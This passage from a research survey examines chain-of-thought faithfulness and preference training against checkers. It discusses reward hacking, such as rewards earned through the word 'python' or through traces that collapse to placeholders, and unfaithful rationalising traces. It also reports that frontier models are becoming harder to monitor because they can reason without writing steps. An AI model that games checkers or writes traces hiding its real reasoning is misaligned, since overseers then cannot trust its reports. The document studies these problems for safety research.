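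$$m^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

With 10% of labels flipped, the best margin is about 2.2. At that margin, each correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.1 and each flipped pair a weight of 0.9. There are nine correct pairs for every flipped one, so the two groups' effects balance.

| Share of labels flipped | Best margin | Log-ratio difference at $\beta = 0.1$ | Initial signal compared with clean labels |
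|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | No limit | 100% |
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 22 | 80% |
| 0.26 | 1.05 | 10.5 | 48% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last column is $1 - 2e$, the size of the average update at the start of training relative to one with perfect labels.

The figure of 0.26 matches the earlier example of a checker that judges 74% of steps correctly. In that example, 6% of pairs were inverted and in 40% the two steps were equally sound. If the labels on equally sound pairs are effectively random, half of those pairs count as flipped, which brings the total to 26%. The same checker does much worse on easy material. When 95% of steps are sound, the effective flip rate is about 0.45, the best margin is about 0.2, and the initial signal is 11% of what clean labels would give.

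The derivation describes what the model learns across many similar comparisons, but a real training set gives each pair one fixed label. A large model can memorise these labels, including the wrong ones, and its margins on the training pairs can then grow well past $m^*$. Repeated passes over a small training set make this more likely.

### Random and systematic errors

The formula assumes that errors are random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the structure of these errors matters more than their rate. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right, and systematic if some feature of the response, such as a particular word or layout, triggers it.

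Their review concerns reinforcement learning, in which models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when they flipped 30%. There is also little evidence from outside the Qwen family, which appears in 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model.

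Systematic errors can do much more damage. In a controlled arithmetic task, a checker that wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, because using the word was an easier way to earn the reward than solving problems. Learned step scorers have a milder version of this problem. When researchers trained a model against one and then rephrased the model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

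DPO trains on fixed pairs, so the model can learn to exploit a loophole in the checker only from features already in those pairs. This gives some protection against bizarre exploits, but it doesn't help when the checker's bias is in the data from the start. The protection also weakens if a developer repeatedly samples from the updated model and builds new pairs.

The formula for $m^*$ shows how strongly DPO can teach an irrelevant feature. Take the pairs in which exactly one text has some feature, such as an unhedged conclusion, and let $q$ be the share in which that text is chosen. If the model can use only this feature to predict the label, its best margin for the feature is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. With an unbiased checker, $q$ is 0.5 and the margin is 0. At 0.9, the margin is 2.2, about twice the margin for soundness with the 74% checker. If the feature always decides the label, as when a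 developer counts every untranslatable step as a failure, the margin has no limit.

Preference training can therefore learn the wrong thing even when the error rate is low. A rare feature may account for few errors overall and still predict the label better than soundness does.

Matching the texts in everything but the reasoning can bring $q$ closer to 0.5. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) generates correct and erroneous chains in symbolic form, then translates both into English with the same background, names and predicates. The researchers made these chains to train step scorers, but chains matched this way could also serve as DPO pairs.

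### VeriCoT's training results

Feng and colleagues tested their pairs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One version learned from randomly chosen traces, and a second learned from traces that had passed both the solver and the premise judge. They then trained the second version further, using DPO on pairs of passing and failing traces.

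| Training | BioASQ pass rate | BioASQ accuracy | ProofWriter pass rate | ProofWriter accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 77.4% | 21.8% | 47.5% |
| Fine-tuning on random traces | 22.9% | 78.5% | 24.6% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuning on verified traces | 22.9% | 79.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuning on verified traces, then DPO | 26.8% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 51.8% |

DPO raised the pass rate on both benchmarks and hardly affected accuracy. On the 340 biomedical questions, about 13 more traces passed and one fewer answer was correct. On the 400 ProofWriter puzzles, about 18 more traces passed and three more answers were correct. With test sets this small, either rise in the pass rate could be due to chance, though it rose on both.

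Fine-tuning had nearly the opposite effect. Training on verified traces gave higher accuracy on both benchmarks than training on random traces, but no higher pass rate. Feng and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to the larger share of correct answers among verified traces. If they are right, filtering the traces by final answer might have worked just as well, at least where an answer key exists.

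The ProofWriter accuracy is also low in absolute terms, since guessing between true and false would score 50%. The untrained model scored slightly below that, perhaps because the questions offered "unknown" as an option, and after all the training it scored slightly above.

The pass rate needs particular care because VeriCoT, the checker that measures it, also labelled the pairs. DPO should raise this rate if it works at all. The new traces may contain better arguments, or they may only be shorter or easier to translate. An independent checker, or people marking the steps without knowing which model wrote them, could distinguish between these explanations.

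On BioASQ, the share of passing traces with a correct answer fell from 85.5% to 83.5%, so the additional passes are not obviously better solutions. On ProofWriter, the share rose from 81.5% to 82.8%. Feng and colleagues did not test whether the traces became more faithful, so the experiment provides no evidence either way.

### Results from other checkers

ORACLE, which builds its pairs from steps that a reasoning engine could or could not execute, has larger headline gains. Yang and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12,000 fine-tuning examples and 2,000 pairs. ORACLE beat self-rewarding, in which the model scores its own traces to make the pairs, by an average of 2.7 points across the three models and six benchmarks, and by 3.7 to 5.7 points on ProofWriter.

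Only a small part of that lead comes from the engine. When Yang and colleagues removed just the engine from data generation, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on average, with individual results ranging from a loss of 1.9 to a gain of 0.4. Removing the DPO stage lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on average. The fixed template, the search and the fine-tuning data probably account for much of the rest of the lead. The engine's contribution may well be real, though, since accuracy was higher with it in 15 of 18 cases.

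*Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (Leang, Hong and colleagues, ACL 2025) uses Lean to check solutions to synthetic mathematics problems. Two versions of GPT-4o solved each problem, and GPT-4o then translated the solutions into Lean. If a translation didn't run, GPT-4o received the error message and tried again, up to five times, which raised the share that ran from 60% to 87%. If Lean verified both solutions, the researchers used them for fine-tuning. If it verified one and rejected the other, the two became a preference pair. If it rejected both, the researchers discarded them.

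Leang and colleagues trained five open models on the full set of 3,508 examples. They mostly report gains over the same model before training, prompted to reason step by step. Against that baseline, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 82.4% to 83.8% on GSM8K and from 53.5% to 57.1% on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Mistral 7B gained 5.6 points on one arithmetic benchmark but lost 0.8 on GSM8K.

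In a further test with Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on verified solutions gave 81.6% on GSM8K, slightly below the model's score before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on rejected solutions gave 80.9%. The difference is about nine problems out of 1,319, so the verdicts made little difference to fine-tuning. Adding DPO after fine-tuning on verified solutions raised accuracy by 2.2 points, to 83.8%. The contrast between solutions may therefore have been more useful than the verified solutions, but no DPO run used pairs with other labels.

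Lean's verdicts were fairly accurate here. They differed from human annotation in 8 of 54 cases, compared with 19 for o1-mini, a language model acting as the judge.

Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Logical Reasoning in Language Models via Symbolically-Guided Monte Carlo Process Supervision*, generate symbolic reasoning traces and label each step by Monte Carlo estimation. As in Math-Shepherd, this usually means scoring a step by how often continuations sampled from it reach the right answer. A step scorer trained on these labels selects further traces for fine-tuning and DPO. Tan and colleagues report gains on two logic benchmarks, FOLIO and LogicAsker, for both open and frontier models, and better results on claim verification, which was not part of the training. However, Pan and colleagues note in their survey of reward modelling that a sampled continuation can reach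 the correct answer through invalid reasoning, which gives the step before it undeserved credit.

Lu, Zhu and Yu's test of their near-miss method has the most useful control. They trained three 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on about 10,000 near-miss pairs and compared them with the same models after DPO on random pairs labelled only by the final answer. They used the same pool of solutions, number of training steps and settings for both, and averaged the results over several runs of each.

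| Starting model | GSM8K before DPO | GSM8K, random pairs | GSM8K, near misses | MATH before DPO | MATH, random pairs | MATH, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 71.9% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 55.3% | 54.5% | 57.2% |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 76.3% | 77.1% | 80.1% | 65.2% | 64.1% | 67.1% |
| Mathematics specialist | 83.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% | 76.2% | 75.3% | 77.7% |

MATH is a set of competition problems. Random pairs helped slightly on the easier benchmark and hurt slightly on the harder one, while near misses helped on both. Near misses beat random pairs by 1.6 to 3.0 points in all six comparisons, a more consistent result than any in the other experiments.

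### Which comparisons isolate the checker

To measure what a checker adds, a developer would keep the prompts, the sampled traces, the number of pairs and the training settings fixed, and change only the source of the labels. One run would use the checker's verdicts, another the final answers, and a third random labels. Comparing a trained model with an untrained one cannot isolate the checker's effect, because fine-tuning, extra data and practice with the answer format can all raise accuracy.

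| Source | Models | Training data | Compared with | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Drawn from about 5,000 questions per benchmark | No DPO | −0.3 and +0.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | Three, 7B to 8B | 12,000 examples and 2,000 pairs | No engine | −0.4 to +1.9 |
| Leang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 3,508 examples in all | No DPO | +2.2 |
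| Lu, Zhu and Yu | Three, 1.5B | About 10,000 pairs | Random pairs labelled by final answer | +1.6 to +3.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | Four, 7B to 8B | 16 pairs per problem | Step-DPO | +0.3 to +3.2 |

Each of these comparisons changes more than the labels. The experiments with VeriCoT and Lean remove DPO, so they measure the combined effect of the verdicts and another round of training. The comparison by Xu and colleagues changes the pairs and the loss as well as the scorer.

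ORACLE's test without the engine comes closer to isolating the effect of better preference labels, since the other stages stay in place. But the engine also guides the search and supplies the results of the steps it executes, so it affects the fine-tuning data as well as the pairs. The share of its 0.6-point gain that comes from better preference labels is therefore unknown.

Lu, Zhu and Yu run the most controlled comparison, and their result is the best evidence here that a checker can improve DPO beyond what answer labels provide. However, they changed the selection and the weights together, so separating the two effects would require training on the same near misses with equal weights. Unlike VeriCoT, their checker needs a reference solution to compare each solution with.

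## Why a passed check does not establish faithfulness

The training results above concern accuracy and pass rates. Neither can stand in for a measurement of faithfulness, however good the checker is, for the following reason:

1. A checker's verdict depends on the problem and the text of the trace. The checker may also use a solver, a source document or an answer key, but these are the same whichever model wrote the text.
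2. Faithfulness also depends on how the model produced its answer.
3. Two models can write the same trace for the same problem, one by working from the written steps and the other after reaching the answer by a different internal route.
4. The checker gives both traces the same verdict, but only one of them is faithful. If we read the verdict as a judgement of faithfulness, it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

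The two ways of adding 36 and 59 described earlier are an example. A randomized checker does no better, because both traces have the same chance of passing.

Shen and colleagues define a detector of unfaithful traces as a function of only the question and the trace. No such function can be right in every case, but a detector can still look for the visible signs that their annotators relied on, such as skipped steps.

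A checker that reads only the text can therefore correlate with faithfulness at best. The strength of the correlation depends on how much more often faithful traces pass than unfaithful ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unfaithful}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{faithful})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unfaithful})} \times \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}$$

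A rough calculation from the labels in FaithCoT-Bench suggests that passing an answer checker is only weak evidence that a trace is faithful. Of the traces that the annotators judged faithful, 76% had a correct answer, compared with 48% of the unfaithful ones. The first ratio on the right is therefore 1.6, and learning that the answer is correct raises the probability that the trace is faithful from 67% to 77%.

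The ratio also changes with the models and the questions. On AQuA's algebra problems, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B (88.6% versus 75.3%), but a slightly larger share of its traces was unfaithful (26% versus 22%).

### When a model needs its written steps

This argument is weaker when a problem is too hard for a given model to solve without writing anything down. If the model writes valid steps and reaches the right answer, it probably used the steps, because it had no other way to reach the answer. A second model that wrote the same steps without using them would have to be able to solve the problem without writing, which the first model can't do.

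Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly when it writes a trace and a share $b$ when it must answer without one. Then at least $(a-b)/a$ of its correct answers with a trace are to questions it got wrong without one. If $a$ is 90%, this minimum is about 94% when $b$ is 5%, but only a third when $b$ is 60%.

This shows that writing something helped. To conclude that the model used the particular steps that the checker passed, several other things have to be true:

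- The model had no shortcut, such as a hint in the prompt, a memorised answer, or answer options that it could eliminate.
- The benefit came from the content of the steps. Each extra token also gives the model more computation, which it could use for something that the text doesn't mention.
- The answer depended on the steps in question. A long trace can contain valid steps that made no difference.
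- The test without a trace was fair. A model that always writes out its reasoning may do badly when told to answer at once, even if it has the ability to work silently.

All of these are facts about the model that someone has to establish by running it under different conditions. The reply therefore works only with evidence that the checker doesn't have. With that evidence, a pass can be informative, especially for small models on problems well beyond what they can solve without writing out their reasoning.

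The range of such problems is shrinking for the strongest models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor these models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

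The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are.

A separate test on a wider range of tasks supports the same conclusion. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without a reasoning trace is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted a length of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

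In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve models' ability to reason without a written trace. Developers pursue both anyway, so this ability will probably keep improving.

A grade-school word problem takes a person a few minutes at most, so a model like Astra can presumably solve it without writing out any steps. A valid written solution from Astra is therefore weak evidence of how it got the answer. Astra may still use the steps it writes, but there is no longer a reason to presume that it does. The models in the training experiments above are far weaker, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so they may well need to write out their steps even for problems of this kind.

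### Six tests of faithfulness

Researchers learn more than they could from the text alone by changing the trace, the prompt or the model and observing what happens to the answer. Lanham and colleagues introduced four such tests in 2023: cutting the trace short, inserting a mistake, replacing the trace with filler and paraphrasing it. Other researchers have planted hints in the prompt or made the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step.

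| Test | What the researcher does | Result that counts as faithful | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | Removes the later steps and requests an answer | The answer changes | The model may complete the missing steps silently, or they may only have repeated earlier work |
| Inserting a mistake | Alters a step and lets the model continue from there | The answer follows the mistake | A model that notices the mistake and corrects for it looks unfaithful |
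| Filler | Replaces the whole trace with dots | The answer changes | On an easy question the answer stays the same even if the model normally uses its steps |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the steps without changing their meaning | The answer stays the same | The answer also stays the same if the model ignores the trace |
| Planting a hint | Adds a cue for a different answer, and keeps the cases where the model switches to it | The trace mentions the hint | A trace can mention a hint that had no influence, or omit it and be accurate otherwise |
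| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget one step, then requests an answer without a trace | The answer changes | The training may damage other knowledge |

Suppose a model's trace for 36 + 59 begins "6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1", and a researcher changes "carry 1" to "carry 2". If the model then answers 105, it has clearly used the written carry. If it still answers 95, the test doesn't show whether it ignored the text or read it, noticed the error and corrected it.

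Most of these tests measure whether the text influences the answer, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. Suppose a model carries the 1 internally, reaches 95 and then writes an accurate account of what it did. Replacing that trace with dots would not change the answer, so the filler test would classify it as unfaithful.

Unlearning is different because it changes the model's parameters. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applies it only where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. If making the model forget a step changes the answer it gives without a trace, the step expressed something the model relies on, whether or not the model needed to write it down.

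However, the scoring rule for this test is lenient, because a trace counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. If unlearning a step changed the answer by accident 10% of the time, independently for each step, a six-step trace would count as faithful 47% of the time from such accidents alone.

### Accuracy and self-consistency

Lanham and colleagues also used a measure that takes less compute, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. They treated a high share as a sign of unfaithfulness, since the answers apparently didn't depend on the reasoning. They found the share was lowest for a 13-billion-parameter model and rose again for larger ones, which suggested that more capable models write less faithful traces.

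An accurate model's answers will often match across the two conditions because both are correct. If it answers 95% of questions correctly in each, its answers match on at least 90% of them, even if it uses every step when it writes a trace.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on three families of open models. They found that weak models also agree with themselves, but because they tend to pick the same letter whatever the question. To correct for this, they divided the measure by how often a model chose the same letter after the answer options were shuffled. The corrected measure closely followed accuracy ($R^2 = 0.74$, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship), whereas the uncorrected one hardly did (0.025).

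The correction itself may account for part of the 0.74 correlation. When the options in a four-option question are shuffled, a model that is always right follows the correct answer to its new letter, so it repeats its letter only about 25% of the time. Dividing by 0.25 then multiplies its score by four. A model that always picks A repeats its letter every time, so its score does not change. The correlation therefore does not clearly show that the original measure really measured accuracy, but the simpler point about being right twice still holds.

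A more general objection, which Bentham and colleagues attribute to Parcalabescu and Frank, is that tests comparing one output with another measure self-consistency, and a model can be consistent without describing its process. Such a test can detect one particular kind of unfaithfulness, so passing it rules out only that kind.

### Does a missing hint make a trace unfaithful?

Many of the claims that models are widely unfaithful come from experiments that plant hints in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava reproduced the usual result with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used three types of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion about the answer at the start of the prompt, the answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its trace didn't mention the hint at least 80% of the time, for every model, dataset and type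 of hint.

They then applied other tests to the same traces. Under the filler test, more than 20% of the traces counted as faithful in many settings, and 60% did in one. Under unlearning, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces that the test could assess counted as faithful. Gemma-3-4B did relatively well on filler and badly on unlearning. The percentage of a model's traces that are faithful therefore means little unless the test is named.

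Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace will always leave things out because it compresses a great deal of computation into a few sentences. On their view, a trace that omits the hint is incomplete, but the omission alone doesn't prove it unfaithful. They offer two kinds of evidence.

One is that the hint often turns up if the model tries again. They sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions the hint. If $n$ traces switched to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the estimate for a question is:

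$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor's opinion and $k = 16$, this came close to 0.9 for Gemma and stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. It barely rose with metadata or black squares.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the figure for 16 traces would be 0.89, even though 87% of traces would still omit it. Zaman and Srivastava consider whether the measure just picks out a few lucky traces, and reply that the estimate rises steadily with $k$ and behaves differently for different hints. But the formula can never fall as $k$ grows, and we would expect a flat curve if the model almost never mentions that type of hint.

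Their other evidence is better. They measured how much of the hint's influence passes through the text. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the trace the model writes for $x$, and $c_h$ the trace it writes for $x_h$. With $p_h$ for the probability of the hinted answer, the direct and indirect effects are:

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

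The direct effect is how much the probability of the hinted answer changes when the hint is added but the old trace is kept. The indirect effect is how much it changes when the question stays plain but the trace is replaced with the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. If the probability is 10% at first, 30% with only the hint added and 50% with only the trace swapped, the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40.

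When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when the metadata revealed the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. In many of these cases, then, the text of the trace affected the answer.

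A trace that produces the model's answer may still be unfaithful. Suppose a hint points to C, the model writes a one-sided case for C, and it then answers C because of that case. A reader would conclude that the arguments led to C, without learning that the hint determined which arguments the model wrote. Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention the hint doesn't discredit everything else in a trace. But if the model would have answered differently without the hint, the trace has left out what an auditor would most want to know.

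Their measurements also relied on a language model to decide whether each trace mentioned the hint, which it did poorly. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. It still agreed with human annotation 80% of the time, probably because mentions were rare and it was usually right to report none. When Zaman and Srivastava restricted the filler and unlearning tests to traces containing none of the hint's words, the results held.

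*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Zaman and Srivastava were answering an earlier version of that paper. The two groups disagree less in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues would keep using traces for communication and monitoring, as long as people verify them in other ways, and Zaman and Srivastava recommend reporting several tests side by side.

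### Unfaithful traces on ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, so tests that use them don't show how often models write unfaithful traces in normal use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces using pairs of plain questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The right answer is Yes to one and No to the other. They gave 4,834 such pairs to 15 frontier models and sampled ten responses to each question.

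A pair of questions was flagged only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to that type of question had to lean towards Yes or No by at least 5 points, and the question it did worse on had to be the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered No. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and again answered No. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered No to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%.

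A checker would pass the trace about the hemispheres because it is valid and reaches the right answer. But if a bias towards answering No produced both answers, that trace is as unfaithful as the one about continents. The evidence for this is the model's behaviour on another question, which is not available to a checker that judges one trace at a time.

| Model | Share of pairs flagged |
|---|---|
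| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

Reasoning models did much better, though more reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly higher rate with a limit of 64,000 tokens than with 1,024. On some questions, it declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit but invented reasons for a Yes or a No under the higher one. All of these models are now old, and the rates may not apply to current ones.

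Arcuschin and colleagues can't fully rule out that different wordings lead a model to recall different facts, in which case each trace could be a faithful record of what the model recalled. But they found cases where a model kept its facts fixed for one version of a question and altered them for the other, always in a way that favored the same answer. They also trained probes that could partly detect this bias before the model started writing. They describe the evidence as preliminary. When they sampled many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, 76% of the flagged pairs remained, so about a quarter of the flags for those models may have been noise.

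The method detects only one kind of failure, so a low rate of that failure doesn't mean that nearly all of a model's traces are faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues say they measure "behavioural faithfulness", which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for a trace to match the model's internal computation.

They also found a kind of unfaithfulness that a validity checker could catch, because the flaw is visible in the text. On hard mathematics problems, models sometimes jumped to a correct answer through a plainly illogical step and presented the result as proved. When asked about the step separately, the same model classified it as illogical, so the written argument can't have been what justified the answer.

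### Judges and detectors

A model judge that reads only the trace has the same limit as a solver, and it can also misjudge the text. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions in which human markers had approved every step, and used a language model to replace one step in each with a plausible but illogical version. They then tested three judges on both the single step with its context and the whole solution.

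| Judge | Altered steps caught | Sound steps wrongly flagged | Altered solutions flagged | Sound solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

The judges did reasonably well when told which step to examine. But when given whole solutions, they reported errors in 40% to 55% of the error-free ones. Even o4-mini, the best of the judges, identified the exact step that had been altered in only 68% of cases.

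The judges had even more trouble detecting missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and had the judges rate its completeness from 0 to 4. The average rating remained around 3. Skipped steps were the most common sign of unfaithfulness in FaithCoT-Bench, making up 24% of the signs that annotators recorded. The three judges date from 2025, and newer models would probably do better on both tasks, but they would still be judging validity and completeness, which is what Mittal and Arike mean by "faithfulness".

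The same-text argument need not apply to a detector with access to the model that wrote the trace. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents one such detector, VERITAS. At each layer, it translates the model's internal state into the words that state makes the model more likely to produce. It learns from pairs of faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question which words distinguish the two, and at which layers and stages of the trace. A simple classifier then scores new traces by how strongly those words appear in the internal states and how they change over the trace.

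In the faithful traces, the internal states stayed close to the content of the question, and words about checking became more prominent towards the end. In the unfaithful traces, the states moved away from the question early, and words about explaining and reporting became dominant. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had stopped working on the problem and was writing up an answer.

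Wang, He and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the faithful traces a detector classifies correctly and the unfaithful traces it classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. VERITAS averaged 0.75 with Qwen3 and 0.74 with Llama 3.1 across FaithCoT-Bench's four subjects and a second benchmark, BonaFide. The best alternative for each model scored 0.66 and 0.64, respectively. With Qwen3, the method of cutting the trace short averaged 0.61. A model judge averaged 0.57 on the FaithCoT-Bench subjects and scored 0.44 on the biomedical questions, which is worse than guessing.

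Using only an answer key to label traces with correct answers faithful and all others unfaithful would score 0.64 on the FaithCoT-Bench counts given earlier. This crude rule appears to do better than text-based judges, which is not a good sign for them, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because those counts pool all the subjects and models.

In the Qwen3 results, VERITAS may also be examining the computation of a model that did not write the traces. Qwen3 is not one of the four models whose traces Shen and colleagues had annotated. If it processed those traces, its internal states show how it read the text, not how another model wrote it. Those states would then depend only on the question and the text, so the same-text argument would apply to them in full.

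Even when a detector examines the right model, its score is only as reliable as the labels. The FaithCoT-Bench annotators agreed closely with each other, but they would have had no grounds for giving different labels to identical traces that two models had produced by different processes. A detector that correctly distinguished those traces would score lower as a result.

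## What happens to faithfulness when a model is trained against a checker

A verdict on a trace can't show which process produced the trace, but training on many verdicts could still change how much a model relies on what it writes. Several experiments from 2026 bear on this, though none trains a model with DPO on pairs labelled by a checker. Most use reinforcement learning, and one adds a loss on the model's internal activations.

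The reinforcement learning results partly carry over to preference pairs. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several outputs for the same prompt. Each output's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Updates raise the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lower the probability of those with a negative advantage. If a group has one pass (reward 1) and one fail (reward 0), the advantages are 1 and −1. Apart from any correction for length, the update then has the direction $g_w - g_l$, the same as the first DPO update on that pair.

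After that, the methods diverge, because GRPO keeps sampling new outputs while DPO keeps training on the same pairs. GRPO results are therefore better evidence of what a checker's preferences encourage than of the final result of DPO training.

### Whether the answer depends on the trace

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for correct answers and measured two properties of the traces before and after training.

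Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its trace. Take a trace of $T$ tokens that ends in the answer $y$, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to $y$ if it has to answer after only the first $k$ tokens. Then:

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how different two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, $y$ and anything else. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

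Suppose a model adding 36 and 59 gives 95 a probability of 0.9 from the first token of the trace to the last. Its CIR is 0, because the trace doesn't change the probability. If the probability is instead 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second half, the divergence is 0.53 for the first half and 0 afterwards, so the CIR is 0.27.

This measure applies the test of cutting a trace short at every possible point. As described earlier, a model may complete the missing steps without writing them out. The measure can also understate the trace's effect when the answer's probability stays low. If that probability climbs from 0.02 to 0.10 over the trace, the divergence never exceeds about 0.02, even though the trace made the answer five times as likely. Yu and colleagues interpret a CIR near zero as a sign that the model's answer was effectively fixed before it began to write. That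 is plausible when the model's final confidence is high, but less so when it is low.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the trace contains enough to recover the answer. Yu and colleagues delete the stated answer from the trace and ask GPT-4o mini to follow the remaining text to an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. SR depends only on the question and the text, so on its own it can't measure faithfulness. It is closer to a checker's verdict, so it is useful to compare with CIR.

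The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B and 40 kinds of puzzle, such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, so training on correct answers was about as likely to lower it as to raise it. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, and SR fell on 17.

Changes in accuracy correlated only weakly with changes in CIR (0.17, which could be due to chance) and more strongly with changes in SR (0.57). CIR and SR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. That threshold describes those 40 puzzles and isn't general, because in a separate test on hard competition mathematics, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42 with an accuracy gain of 45 points, from 11% to 56%.

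Some traces almost disappeared. On one set of matrix puzzles, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, its trace ended up as "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

The likely explanation is that the models could learn to solve these puzzles without written reasoning. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained models to answer the same tasks directly. The models that wrote traces finished about 5 points behind the direct-answer models on tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, and 18 points ahead on the other tasks. Rewarding correct answers does not train a model to keep its trace useful if it can learn to do without one.

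SR and CIR need separate treatment because, in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, SR generally rose during training while CIR remained close to zero on some tasks. On those tasks, traces could become easier to check without the answers depending on them, and this might well appear as an improvement in a checker's pass rate.

### Making the trace matter

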